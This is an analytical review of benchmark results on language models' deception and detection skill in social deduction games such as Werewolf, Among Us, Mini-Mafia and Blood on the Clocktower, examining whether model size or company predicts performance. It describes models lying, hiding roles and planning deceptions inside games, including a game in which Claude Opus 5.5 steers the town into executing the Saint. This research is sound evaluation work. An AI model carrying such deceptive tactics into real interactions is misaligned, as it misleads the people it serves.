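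Vote accuracy is more useful when the models differ widely in skill. In SocialGym's Werewolf, it ranged from 16% for Qwen3-1.7B's villagers to 77% for GPT-5-mini's, so it can show that a small model is failing to find Werewolves, even if it can't rank eight leading models.

The margin and speed of victory varied little in Game Arena. Neither is part of the goal, so a Werewolf that wins slowly and narrowly has still fully met it. Rewarding fast or large wins could also favor models that take unnecessary risks.

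Another option is to have a language model grade the transcript. He et al. had Qwen3.8-27B score every player in SocialGym on seven aspects of social behavior. When two players in the same game had different results, the judge gave the more successful player the higher score 92.5% of the time, counting ties as half. But one of the seven aspects was whether the player achieved its goal, and without it the agreement fell to 81%. The judge could also see the outcome in the transcript, so even the lower figure may reflect knowledge of who won. Ending the transcripts before the result is clear would better test whether the judge can recognize good play.

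## Which differences between model sizes hold up

*Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) reported that more advanced language models are better liars, and researchers still cite this result. In August 2026, for example, *Lies We Can See* cited it as evidence that stronger models deceive through more persuasive discussion.

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it, so "4B" means four billion parameters. Google and Alibaba publish the sizes of their open Gemma and Qwen models, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't for their commercial models, so comparing those commercial models is at best an indirect test of size.

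### The original evidence

In Hoodwinked, players search a four-room house for the key that lets them out, and one player is secretly a killer. After each murder, every survivor makes a statement, then votes on whom to banish. One model played the killer and another played all the innocent players, with 50 or 100 games per matchup. The table shows how often the players banished the killer.

| Innocents | Ada as killer | Curie as killer | GPT-3.5 as killer | GPT-4 as killer |
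|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 48% | 14% | 25% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 72% | 46% | 26% |

O'Gara compared each pair of models as the killer against the same innocents. The more advanced model escaped banishment more often in 18 of the 24 comparisons, including all 16 between a GPT-3 model and a newer one, but in only 2 of the other 8. Curie did better than Ada against only one of the four groups of innocents, although Curie is larger, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 against only one.

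The table therefore shows a difference between two generations of models. Players banished the GPT-3 killers in 57% of games on average and the newer killers in 30%, a difference far too large to be luck. But OpenAI also trained the two generations differently. Comparing Ada with Curie comes closest to testing size alone, and players banished Curie, the larger model, more often.

The same table is almost as strong evidence that detection improved. GPT-3 innocents banished the killer in 32% of games on average, and the newer innocents did so in about 54%, a gain of 23 percentage points, compared with 27 for the killers.

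A killer that is rarely banished doesn't necessarily win often, because innocents can also win by escaping, and the more advanced killers let more of them escape in 79% of the comparisons. The harness also cut the earliest turns from GPT-3 prompts that were too long for the model, which may have made the GPT-3 players seem worse.

O'Gara looked for evidence that discussion was responsible. Players who had not seen the murder were less likely to vote for the more advanced killer in 19 of 24 comparisons, while the comparisons for eyewitnesses split almost evenly. This suggests that the more advanced killers did better in discussion, but it doesn't show that they lied more skillfully. Players who hadn't seen the murder would also vote more often for a killer whose statements barely made sense.

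### Larger tests in 2025

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) concluded in *Among Us* that the most advanced models are much better than others at deception but not at detecting it. They ran 2,054 games with 18 models. Each game had two impostors and five crewmates, all played by randomly chosen models, and each model got a separate Elo rating for each role.

The sizes of the two teams could produce this result even if models improved equally on both sides. A model in one seat makes up half of the impostor team but only a fifth of the crew. If upgrading every seat on either team adds 30 points, and each seat contributes equally, then upgrading one impostor adds 15 points and upgrading one crewmate adds 6. The gap between models would then look two and a half times as large for deception as for detection.

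Each model also played about 570 crew seats and about 230 impostor seats. The extra crew games make the crew ratings more precise, but not less compressed. In the researchers' plot of the two ratings, most reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) lie on the deception side of the diagonal, but compressed crew ratings would put strong models there anyway.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also ran 400 games with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4. Llama did better as an impostor and Phi-4 did better as a crewmate, which they present as part of a trend in which larger models are relatively more deceptive. But the two models come from different companies and differ in more than size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

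*Among Them* (Idziejczak et al., 2025) found no advantage for larger models. It also used a version of Among Us, but it took a smaller and a larger model from each of four families and had every model play every other model on both sides. Across 640 games, small and large models did not differ significantly in wins (p = 0.991).

The seating in this experiment is much better for comparing sizes, although Llama 3.1 (8B and 405B) is the only family whose sizes are public. The small number of games is a bigger limitation. The small models together played 320 games as the impostor, and so did the large models. With that many games, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points in impostor win rates, so it could easily miss a difference of 5 points.

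The rules also affect which impostors look good. GPT-4o spent 76% of its rounds as an impostor pretending to do tasks, and its games often reached the 40-round limit, at which point the crew wins. In the game by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, the impostors win if time runs out, so the same cautious play would count as poor deception in one study and good deception in the other.

Some impostors lost because they revealed their own role, a mistake that has little to do with lying. Impostors gave themselves away in 31 games, for example by starting a public message with "As Dave the impostor". Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the impostor in 23 of these, more than a quarter of its 80 games in that role. The crew directly noticed the mistake in only 8 of the 31 games.

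### Mini-Mafia and the cost of staying silent

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Mafia to a single conversation. In its version, Mini-Mafia, the mafioso always kills one of two villagers, and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote. The remaining villager must decide which of the other two to believe.

This makes it possible to rate three skills separately. If *p* is the mafioso's chance of winning, Costa and Vicente's formula is

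ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d),

where *m* measures how well the mafioso deceives, *d* how well the detective discloses what it knows, and *v* how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If *m* and *d* are equal, or *v* is zero, the mafioso wins half the time.

One study ran 14,000 games with ten models and found "no uniform advantage for larger models". Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst, voting correctly 50.6% of the time. These results are surprising, but nobody outside the companies that made these two models knows how many parameters either one has.

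A rough test of size is to compare the three small open models, which have 7B to 8B parameters, with the other seven. Costa and Vicente tested every model in each role against the same five opponent models, with 100 games per opponent. Averaging their published win counts gives the following win rates:

| Role | Three small open models | Other seven models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafioso (deceives) | 22% | 33% | 11 points |
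| Villager (detects) | 56% | 66% | 9 points |
| Detective (discloses) | 41% | 70% | 29 points |

The small models did worse than the larger models in every role, and the gap was by far the widest for the detective, who only has to tell the truth convincingly. In 69.9% of its games as the detective, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role. With Llama excluded, the small models still trailed by about 20 points in this role.

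Formatting could explain some of this silence, because the harness shows the other players that someone "remained silent" if a message isn't in the required format. The small models also ran in compressed versions, which may have weakened them. When Costa and Vicente replaced their long prompt with one of 12 words, the new deception scores correlated at only 0.5 with the originals, so the ranking of models as liars depends partly on the instructions.

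### Which steps on SocialGym's ladders remain

The best current evidence comes from SocialGym, because He and colleagues tested three sizes each of Google's Gemma3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The ratings combine all six hidden-role games. The last column shows the published intervals widened by a factor of 2.5, because SocialGym counts one team result several times.

| Model | Hidden-role rating | Published interval | Corrected interval (approximate) |
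|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 903 | 888–918 | 865–940 |
| Gemma3-12B | 1038 | 1023–1053 | 1000–1075 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1053 | 1038–1068 | 1015–1090 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 857 | 842–873 | 820–895 |
| Qwen3-4B | 916 | 901–931 | 880–955 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1026 | 1009–1042 | 985–1065 |

The difference between two of these ratings has a margin of error of about 55 points. Two of the four steps up in model size easily exceed it: the 135 points from Gemma3-4B to Gemma3-12B, and the 110 points from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B. Gemma3-27B's 15-point lead over Gemma3-12B is well within the margin.

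The 59-point difference between Qwen3-1.7B and 4B just exceeds the margin when tested alone, but not after a Holm correction for testing four steps. These two models also differ in more than size, because the 4B model is a separate release, Instruct-2507. Comparing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-32B avoids this problem, and their 169-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Invalid moves probably don't explain the large steps either. Outside the card game Bohnanza, the worst model's replies were unusable 5.9% of the time. If this made it miss a turn in 46% of its games, and missing a turn lowered its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, the model would lose about 35 Elo points. That is a quarter of the step from Gemma3-4B to 12B, but more than half of the step from Qwen3-1.7B to 4B. To explain the whole Gemma step, a missed turn would have to lower the chance of winning by about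 40 percentage points.

Ratings seem to jump once rather than rise steadily with model size. SocialGym's four open models with at most 4B parameters are rated from 857 to 916, and the three with at least 12B are rated from 1026 to 1053. Qwen3-32B is rated slightly below Gemma3-12B, although it has more than twice as many parameters. The data can't show where between 4B and 12B the improvement happens, or whether models much larger than 32B would do better.

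### How well larger models find hidden opponents

Votes measure detection more directly than wins do. The table shows how often models on the majority side voted for a hidden opponent. For Resistance, it shows how often the teams they proposed had no Spy. A dagger marks results that were not reliably better than random choices.

| Game | Chance | Gemma3 4B / 12B / 27B | Qwen3 1.7B / 4B / 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
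| Werewolf | 39–43% | 36%† / 59% / 65% | 16%† / 37%† / 63% |
| Undercover | 33–44% | 40%† / 68% / 75% | 38%† / 55% / 72% |
| Spyfall | 36–39% | 60% / 61% / 51% | 31%† / 41%† / 51% |
| Chameleon | 25% | 6%† / 32%† / 37% | 20%† / 24%† / 24%† |
| Insider | 25% | 44% / 20%† / 19%† | 75% / 23%† / 48% |
| Resistance | 18–26% | 31%† / 19%† / 20%† | 19%† / 29% / 20%† |

In Werewolf and Undercover, larger models did much better in both families. This pattern did not hold in the other games. Gemma3-4B was at least as accurate as Gemma3-27B in Spyfall, and none of the Gemma models was reliably better than chance in Resistance. In Insider, smaller Gemma models did better than larger ones, and the smallest Qwen model did best because its poor questions forced the Insider to reveal itself.

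The four models with at most 4B parameters each failed to beat chance reliably in four to six of the six games, while the three larger open models each failed in two or three. This supports a difference between the groups, but it doesn't mean that a 12B model can generally find hidden players.

More results may also need daggers, because He et al. treat votes from the same game as independent. The least secure results are those only slightly above chance, such as Qwen3-4B's 29% in Resistance.

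Werewolf also provides some evidence that larger models make better use of information as it accumulates. Between the first and second days, accuracy rose from 60% to 74% for Gemma3-27B and from 59% to 74% for Qwen3-32B, but fell from 42% to 16% for Gemma3-4B and from 45% to 14% for Qwen3-4B.

However, each of those two small models cast at most 25 votes on the second day. A vote for a dead player counts as wrong, and more players are dead by then. Accuracy could therefore have fallen because small models lost track of who was alive, not because they misjudged who was lying.

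### Whether size helps the majority more than the minority

Undercover seems to provide strong evidence that models differ more in detection than in deception. The ten models' ratings span 706 points on the majority side but only 214 on the minority side. Strong majority players cast 90% to 98% of their first-round votes for an Undercover (a minority player), compared with 40% expected by chance.

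Undercover is an unusual test of deception, though, because its minority players, the Undercovers, first have to work out from the others' descriptions that their word differs from the majority's. GPT-5-mini was the only model that then switched to describing the majority's word. In one game, its two Undercovers had "microscope" and the majority had "telescope". After someone mentioned an observatory, one Undercover talked about studying distant objects in the sky, and the Undercovers won.

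Players who blended in this way were eliminated in the first round 19% of the time, compared with 37% for those who kept describing their own word. A model must make the right inference before its skill at lying matters, which may be why most minority ratings are so close together.

The other games don't show the same pattern. The next table shows how the gap between a model's minority-side and majority-side ratings changes from the smallest to the largest model in each family. A negative number means the majority side gained more from the increase in size.

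| Game | Gemma3, 4B to 27B | Qwen3, 1.7B to 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | −291 | +54 |
| Undercover | −298 | about −340 |
| Spyfall | +150 | −106 |
| Resistance | +111 | +269 |
| Chameleon | 0 | +388 |
| Insider | +251 | +246 |
| Average | −13 | +85 |

These numbers are noisy because each rating is based on only 27 games per side. By a rough calculation, a single change has to be around 270 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. The majority's larger gain in Undercover reaches that threshold in both families, and its gain in Werewolf does for Gemma. In Chameleon, Qwen's larger gain, on the minority side, also reaches it.

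The averages have a margin of error of about 110 points, so neither differs reliably from zero. These six games provide no good evidence that size helps the majority more than the minority. A researcher would conclude that it does from Undercover alone, but the opposite from Chameleon with Qwen alone.

#### Measuring beliefs instead of wins

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) used a different method and did find that detection improves with model size while deception doesn't. The experiment covered 21 models and more than 8,700 games of Among Us. At fixed points in each meeting, the harness prompted players to report their beliefs about one another, so Mirakhor could measure whether impostors changed those beliefs.

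Open models with more parameters were better at identifying the impostor, but deception scores stayed about the same across model sizes. In self-play, every model had a deception score below zero, including those whose impostors often won.

This is better evidence about deception than a win rate, but the trend could be flat even if size matters. If nearly all models are bad at changing beliefs in this harness, their scores will be close together regardless of size. An easier version of the game might separate them.

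Mirakhor's findings are compatible with the SocialGym ratings if larger models win more often as the minority for reasons other than persuasive lying. Across 20 models that played each other, impostor ratings correlated at only 0.22 with deception scores and at 0.47 with a measure of impostor survival. Crewmate ratings correlated at 0.81 with detection scores.

With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.22 correlation runs from about −0.25 to 0.60, so a moderate link between winning and deceiving is still possible. The evidence that crewmate ratings reflect detection is much stronger.

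Mirakhor also found that models with better detection tended to do worse as impostors in self-play, with a correlation of −0.62. In self-play, a good detector's impostors face a crew that is better at detecting them, so the correlation doesn't mean that learning to detect lies makes a model a worse liar. Testing all the impostors against the same crew would remove that effect.

### How much of the advantage depends on talk

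The discussion experiment in SocialGym helps explain what larger models do better. When He and colleagues removed the discussion phase from Werewolf, the ten models ranked in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.91), but the gap between the best and worst fell from 725 Elo points to 232.

Some of the remaining 232 points are probably noise. If ten equally good models each played 54 games, luck alone would spread their ratings over about 145 points on average. But the models rank in a similar order, which suggests that the stronger ones keep some real advantage in silent games, perhaps by choosing better targets at night or learning more from earlier votes.

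Most of the difference between strong and weak models therefore appears only when players can talk. Having room to reason before voting seems to explain little of larger models' benefit from discussion, because adding private reasoning to the silent games lowered the Werewolves' win rate only from 73% to 69%.

The advantage therefore comes mainly from what players tell one another. This fits the Mini-Mafia results, in which small models were weakest at disclosing what they knew. The effect of removing discussion depends on the game. In Resistance, it raised the Spies' win rate only from 59% to 70%, because players could still learn from proposed teams, votes and mission results.

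### Games in which smaller models do better

In SocialGym's four bluffing games, the order reverses in both families. These games have no secret teams, but players hide cards, dice or goods and can mislead each other about them. Gemma3's ratings fall from 1019 for the 4B model to 974 for 12B and 954 for 27B. Qwen3's fall from 1003 for 1.7B to 970 for 4B and 965 for 32B.

A small model's high rating in Sheriff of Nottingham isn't good evidence that small models bluff better. In this game, merchants carry bags past a Sheriff, who can inspect them for contraband or accept a bribe. Qwen3-1.7B had the highest rating of all ten models, but it smuggled contraband in only 2% of its bags. As the Sheriff, it inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe, and those bags usually contained contraband.

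Gemma3-4B came second with a similar strategy, smuggling contraband in 6% of its bags and inspecting 64% of the bags that came with a bribe. Both models did well by rarely taking part in the bluffing. GPT-5-mini inspected only 20% of such bags. It collected more gold in bribes, but the merchants whose contraband it let through gained even more.

The reversal is still a reason not to call the improvement in hidden-role games a general increase in deceptive ability. Gemma3-27B clearly beats Gemma3-4B in those games but has the lowest bluffing rating of the ten models.

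### Reasoning effort is a separate variable

Many current models can spend more or less time reasoning before they answer. This changes how a model plays but not its number of parameters, so a comparison of sizes should keep reasoning time fixed. Clocktower Radio has tested five models at two reasoning settings each. The table shows their ratings as of May 2026, with a 95% margin of error for each change in rating.

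| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning | Change | Change in Good win rate | Change in Evil win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1213 | 1386 | +173 ± 112 | +30 points | +11 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1422 | 1561 | +139 ± 71 | +13 points | +9 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 1630 | 1699 | +69 ± 84 | +4 points | +13 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1494 | 1555 | +61 ± 78 | +2 points | +9 points |
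| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 1410 | 1317 | −93 ± 86 | −9 points | −4 points |

For Grok, the comparison is between no separate reasoning and reasoning. The other four compare a low setting with a medium one.

More reasoning clearly raised the ratings of GPT-5 mini and Grok. The increases for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse on both teams with more reasoning, but that drop only just exceeds its margin of error and isn't significant after a Holm correction for five comparisons, so it might disappear with more games. On average, the higher reasoning setting raised these five models' ratings by 70 points, with a margin of error of about 39.

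These results also give little support to the idea that reasoning mainly improves deception. Averaged over the five models, the higher setting raised the win rate by 8 points on the Good team and 7.6 points on the Evil team. Models differed a lot in which team gained more, with GPT-5 mini improving mostly as Good and GPT-5.2 mostly as Evil. The gains could be larger in another harness, because Clocktower Radio already makes every model consider several role assignments before it acts.

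For GPT-5-mini, changing the reasoning setting made about as much difference as moving from the smallest to the largest model on either SocialGym ladder, though the two rating scales aren't directly comparable. SocialGym ran GPT-5-mini at its default reasoning setting but turned reasoning off for Qwen3, which may explain part of GPT-5-mini's 113-point lead over Qwen3-32B in hidden-role games. The lead also can't be counted as an effect of size, because OpenAI hasn't said how large GPT-5-mini is.

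## Which differences between model families hold up

In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash ranked first and second in Werewolf on Game Arena. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that the two models held "the top spots in all rankings". By April, an OpenAI model had taken first place in Werewolf.

A family here means all the models from one company. One model's win is weak evidence about its family, because a family difference should also appear in the company's other models and in other benchmarks.

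### Game Arena's ranking of eight models

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested two models from each of four companies in 31,472 games of Werewolf. The last column converts Gemini 3 Pro's Elo lead over each other model into its expected win rate when the two are on opposite sides.

| Model | Company | Elo (95% interval) | Equilibrium rating | Gemini 3 Pro's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
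| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Google | 151 (144 to 160) | 0.10% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Google | 124 (116 to 132) | −0.36% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 122 (115 to 130) | −1.12% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 110 (103 to 119) | −1.31% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 96 (89 to 105) | −3.67% | 58% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | xAI | 50 (43 to 59) | −5.23% | 64% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 39 (33 to 48) | −5.28% | 66% |
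| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | 0 (fixed) | −6.78% | 70% |

Gemini 3 Pro's lead is very unlikely to be luck, but it is small. The model would beat GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash in about 54 of 100 games, and would lose to even the last-placed model in about 30.

The Elo intervals separate only three pairs of neighbors in the ranking: Gemini 3 Pro from Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Grok 4.1 Fast, and Grok 4 from GPT-5 mini. The game results probably separate more pairs, because each interval also includes the uncertainty about GPT-5 mini's strength. If all eight models' strengths are about equally uncertain, any model's lead over another has a margin of error of about 8 points.

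By that rough calculation, the only tie is between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which are 2 points apart. The head-to-head rankings are a little less certain. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resampled the games, Ranked Pairs placed GPT-5.2 anywhere from second to fourth, and the two Grok models sometimes swapped places.

Both Google models rank above both Anthropic models, which rank above both xAI models. OpenAI's two models, however, are 122 points apart, a wider gap than the one between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. OpenAI ranks second if we compare each company's better model, but third, behind Anthropic, if we compare the average of each company's two models.

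#### What the role results add

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also divide each equilibrium rating into contributions from the four roles. They describe both Gemini models' contributions as positive on both sides, and GPT-5 mini's as severely negative in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast had negative contributions as the Seer, which the researchers interpret as difficulty sharing private information without drawing suspicion.

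The description of Gemini 3 Flash can't be entirely right. Its overall rating is −0.36%, with an interval from −0.67% to −0.05%. If the contributions add up to the rating, at least one of them must be negative.

A negative contribution also doesn't show that a model plays a role badly. The comparison is probably mostly with Gemini 3 Pro, so a good Seer could still have a negative contribution because Gemini 3 Pro is slightly better.

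The weak Seers may lose because they explain themselves badly, but this is a guess. They could also be inspecting the wrong players or dying before they can speak. Checking how often the village believed each model's correct accusations would help separate these causes.

According to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, the models can notice when a player's votes contradict its public claims and use this to build consensus. Even if so, this probably doesn't explain the ranking, because all eight models had nearly the same score for identifying opponents.

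### Google's role in the benchmark

Google owns Kaggle and runs Game Arena, and its own models came first. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also balanced the Werewolf rules by having Gemini 3 Pro play against itself.

The researchers kept changing the rules until Gemini 3 Pro's games looked balanced, and they removed a strategy that had made its villages too strong. This doesn't directly give Gemini an advantage, because all the models play under the same rules and get a similar share of every role over thousands of games. But rules tuned on GPT-5.2's games might have rewarded different habits. Replaying a few thousand games under the standard rules would show whether the models' ranking depends on tuning the rules on Gemini's games.

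Results from other games on the platform are some evidence against a general bias toward Google. In poker, GPT-5.2 came first of ten models, Gemini 3 Flash came sixth, and Gemini 3 Pro came eighth and lost money overall. These results also contradict The Decoder's early report that the Gemini models led every ranking.

Google's lead in Werewolf also did not last long. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported on April 2 that GPT-5.4 had taken first place with an equilibrium rating of 0.08%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at −0.38%. That gap is about as large as the earlier one between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, whose intervals were barely separate.

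### Whether Clocktower Radio agrees

Clocktower Radio is a useful check because it has no apparent connection to Google and uses a different game, harness and seating. Its May 2026 leaderboard covers 27 entries and 1,560 games. It includes four of Game Arena's eight Werewolf models, three of them at two reasoning settings.

| Model | Game Arena Elo | Clocktower Radio, low reasoning | Clocktower Radio, medium reasoning |
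|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 124 | 1494 ± 61 | 1555 ± 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 122 | 1630 ± 61 | 1699 ± 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning on) | 50 | – | 1561 ± 46* |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 1213 ± 66 | 1386 ± 91 |

*Clocktower Radio lists this entry only as "Reasoning", without a level.

GPT-5 mini is the weakest of the four models on both leaderboards. Two unrelated rankings of four models would agree on last place a quarter of the time, so this agreement alone is weak evidence. The gaps are much stronger evidence. At medium reasoning, GPT-5 mini is 169 points behind Gemini 3 Flash, with a margin of error of about 103, and even further behind the other two.

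Formatting errors probably do not explain GPT-5 mini's weak results, since it had the fewest unusable replies of the ten models in SocialGym. It also ranked first there, because He and colleagues tested it mainly against much smaller models. GPT-5 mini is therefore weak only compared with leading models.

The two leaderboards disagree less about Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 than their rankings suggest. Gemini 3 Flash is listed higher on Game Arena, but the two are tied there. On Clocktower Radio, GPT-5.2 leads by 144 points at medium reasoning, with a margin of error of about 75, and by a similar amount at low reasoning. GPT-5.2 may be better at Blood on the Clocktower in particular, or it may have reasoned less on Game Arena, which used each provider's default settings.

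The results for Grok 4.1 Fast differ more clearly between the two benchmarks. It is 74 points behind Gemini 3 Flash on Game Arena but 6 points ahead on Clocktower Radio. The margin of error on that 6-point lead is 67 points, so Grok could still be worse on both. The Game Arena finding that xAI's models trail Google's therefore doesn't clearly carry over to Clocktower Radio.

#### A crowded top eleven

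Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro is first on Clocktower Radio with a rating of 1737 ± 72, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is eleventh with 1613 ± 54. The intervals of the top eleven models all overlap.

MiMo's 124-point lead over Sonnet has a margin of error of about 90 points, so it would be significant if a researcher had chosen that one comparison in advance. It isn't significant after a Holm correction for all 55 pairs among the top eleven models.

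The top of Clocktower Radio's leaderboard was still changing after 1,322 games. Kimi K2.6 was first at that point and had won 25 of its 34 games as Evil (74%, with a 95% interval of 57% to 85%). By the later snapshot, its Evil win rate had fallen to 62% and it had dropped to second. Gemini 3.1 Pro's Evil win rate fell from 55% to 45% over the same period.

The top eleven entries come from seven companies: Xiaomi, Moonshot, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Anthropic. Their best models are within 120 points of one another. The differences within companies are much larger:

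- OpenAI's entries range from 1213 to 1699.
- DeepSeek's two models are rated 1218 and 1684.
- Google's entries range from 1317 to 1691.
- Anthropic's entries range from 1397 to 1617.

Knowing which company made a model is therefore much less useful for predicting its rating than knowing which model it is. Mistral is an exception. Its better entry is rated 1275 ± 89, which is 342 points below Anthropic's best, with a margin of error of about 113, so Mistral's models really were behind those of the seven leading companies in this harness.

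### Different records behind the same rating

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5 mini at low reasoning have almost the same rating on Clocktower Radio, 1218 and 1213. GPT-5 mini won 22% of its games on each side, while DeepSeek won 13% as Good and 37% as Evil.

Evil teams win 40% of all games on the site, so DeepSeek was close to average as Evil. Its Evil win rate matched that of Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, which is rated 343 points higher. Nearly all of DeepSeek's weakness was on the Good side, where the average win rate is 60%. It was the only one of the 27 entries to win more often as Evil than as Good.

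In the earlier snapshot, DeepSeek had the same percentages after only 30 games on each side, which corresponds to 4 wins as Good and 11 as Evil. The interval for its Evil win rate is 22% to 55%, so it could be a fairly poor or a fairly good Evil player. The evidence that it is bad as Good is much stronger, since that interval is 5% to 30%.

DeepSeek V3.2's record as Evil gives little reason to think it deceives poorly, but a reader looking for models that do might choose it because it is near the bottom of the leaderboard.

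The results also shouldn't be attributed to DeepSeek's models in general. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest Evil win rate on the leaderboard, 63%.

### When a model loses as the impostor

QUACK shows the clearest difference between companies' models on the minority side. Yuan and colleagues had each of three models play the Duck, the game's impostor, in 90 games, with 30 games against each of the three models as the crew.

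| Model playing the Duck | Against Claude's crew | Against Gemini's crew | Against GPT-5.5's crew | All games | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.0% | 23.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 8% to 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 23.3% | 27.8% | 20% to 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 32.2% | 24% to 42% |

Claude won less often than Gemini and GPT-5.5 against every crew. It trailed Gemini by 19 points (p ≈ 0.003) and GPT-5.5 by 14 points (p ≈ 0.02), and both differences remain significant after a Holm correction for the three comparisons. The difference between Gemini and GPT-5.5 is too small to be statistically significant.

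The results for the crews are less certain, even though they come from the same number of games. Even the 10-point gap between the best crews (GPT-5.5's) and the worst (Gemini's) is within its 12-point margin of error.

Claude's low win rate as the Duck is therefore probably real, at least on QUACK's one map with one impostor. But it doesn't show why Claude lost. Claude may be bad at deceiving, able but reluctant to deceive, or bad at other parts of the role.

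#### What the existing data can show

Meetings seem to be part of the problem. When Claude was the Duck, an average of 79% of ejections removed it, compared with 68% for GPT-5.5 and 60% for Gemini. Claude's statements may have been less convincing, or the crew may have seen more evidence against it, such as Claude standing near a body.

Against crews run by the other two models, about 24% of Claude's checkable claims as the Duck were false. GPT-5.5's rate against other models' crews was similar, at 22% to 23%, but it won twice as many games overall. A refusal to say anything false therefore can't fully explain the difference in wins, although some of these false claims were probably honest mistakes.

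The games in which Claude played every role are more suggestive, because its Duck apparently made no checkable claims in about half of them, while the Geese made some in most of them. The Duck may avoid specific statements because it is reluctant to lie, or because it has worked out that vague answers are harder to disprove. Reading the transcripts, and any private reasoning the harness recorded, could help distinguish these explanations.

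#### A test for unwillingness

A better test would freeze the game at the start of a meeting, so that the evidence against the Duck is the same every time, and vary only how the researcher asks for a statement. Cui and colleagues used a similar design to study language, keeping the public discussion fixed and telling six models that they were Werewolves but should speak with a villager's goal. The models' language still became more certain and more emotionally intense, so a role can affect how a model speaks even when its goal is not to deceive.

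For the Duck, three versions of the prompt would be useful:

- **The ordinary prompt** gives the role and the goal, as QUACK does now.
- **A permission prompt** adds that all the players have agreed to a game in which lying is allowed and expected.
- **A drafting prompt** asks the model to write the most convincing alibi it can for a character in the transcript, without playing that character.

The same crew would then hear each statement and vote. If Claude's alibis are about as successful as Gemini's under the second or third prompt but not under the first, unwillingness is a good explanation. If they fail under all three, inability is more likely. If Claude's alibis work as well as Gemini's under the ordinary prompt, it is probably losing because of how it moves and kills rather than what it says.

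About 75 trials per prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the permission prompt if it raised the share of Ducks that survive the vote from 13% to 32%, the difference between Claude and Gemini in QUACK. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more trials.

A failed prompt would still leave some doubt, because prompting can bring out much less skill than a model can gain through training. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), prompting and similar methods raised Qwen3-4B's win rate by only about 6 percentage points. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised it from 33% to 81% on the three games used in training, and from 39% to 54% on three others. The opponent in all of these games was the much larger Gemma-3-27B.

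Training can teach new skills, so Qwen's large gain from training doesn't show that it could already play well but didn't. If a few dozen examples produced most of an improvement, that would be better evidence that the ability was already there.

### Results from late 2026

Results from newer Claude models are another reason to doubt that Claude models in general are poor deceivers. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower in which one model played the whole Good team and another the whole Evil team. The games come from Clocktower Bench, which is a separate project from Clocktower Radio.

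In one game, Claude Opus 5.5 played Evil against Claude Opus 4.6. The Good players had correctly identified the Demon, the Evil player who kills at night. One of the Demon's partners could become the new Demon if the old one died. That partner publicly joined the accusers and added that if the game continued after the execution, they should execute a player called Harper the next day.

Harper was the Saint, a Good player whose execution makes Evil win immediately. Harper was sure the game would end with the Demon's death and accepted the deal. The Evil player had already noted in its private reasoning that the town would have no way of knowing that this player had become the Demon.

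This is good evidence that Opus 5.5 can plan a deception and is willing to carry it out in a game. It isn't evidence of how often it does so, because Patel chose this game for being impressive. The Good team also ran on an older, weaker model.

#### GPT-6 Astra's lead

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the strongest model in Patel's tournament, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Patel states that Astra wins about 92% of its games against Opus. A 430-point lead predicts the same rate, so the 92% figure seems to come from the ratings and not from a count of their games.

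The gap is still far too large to be luck. Even if each model had played only 40 games, the margin of error for a difference of this size would be roughly 170 points. But the two models came out seven months apart, so the gap is mainly evidence of how fast models improved, not of a difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

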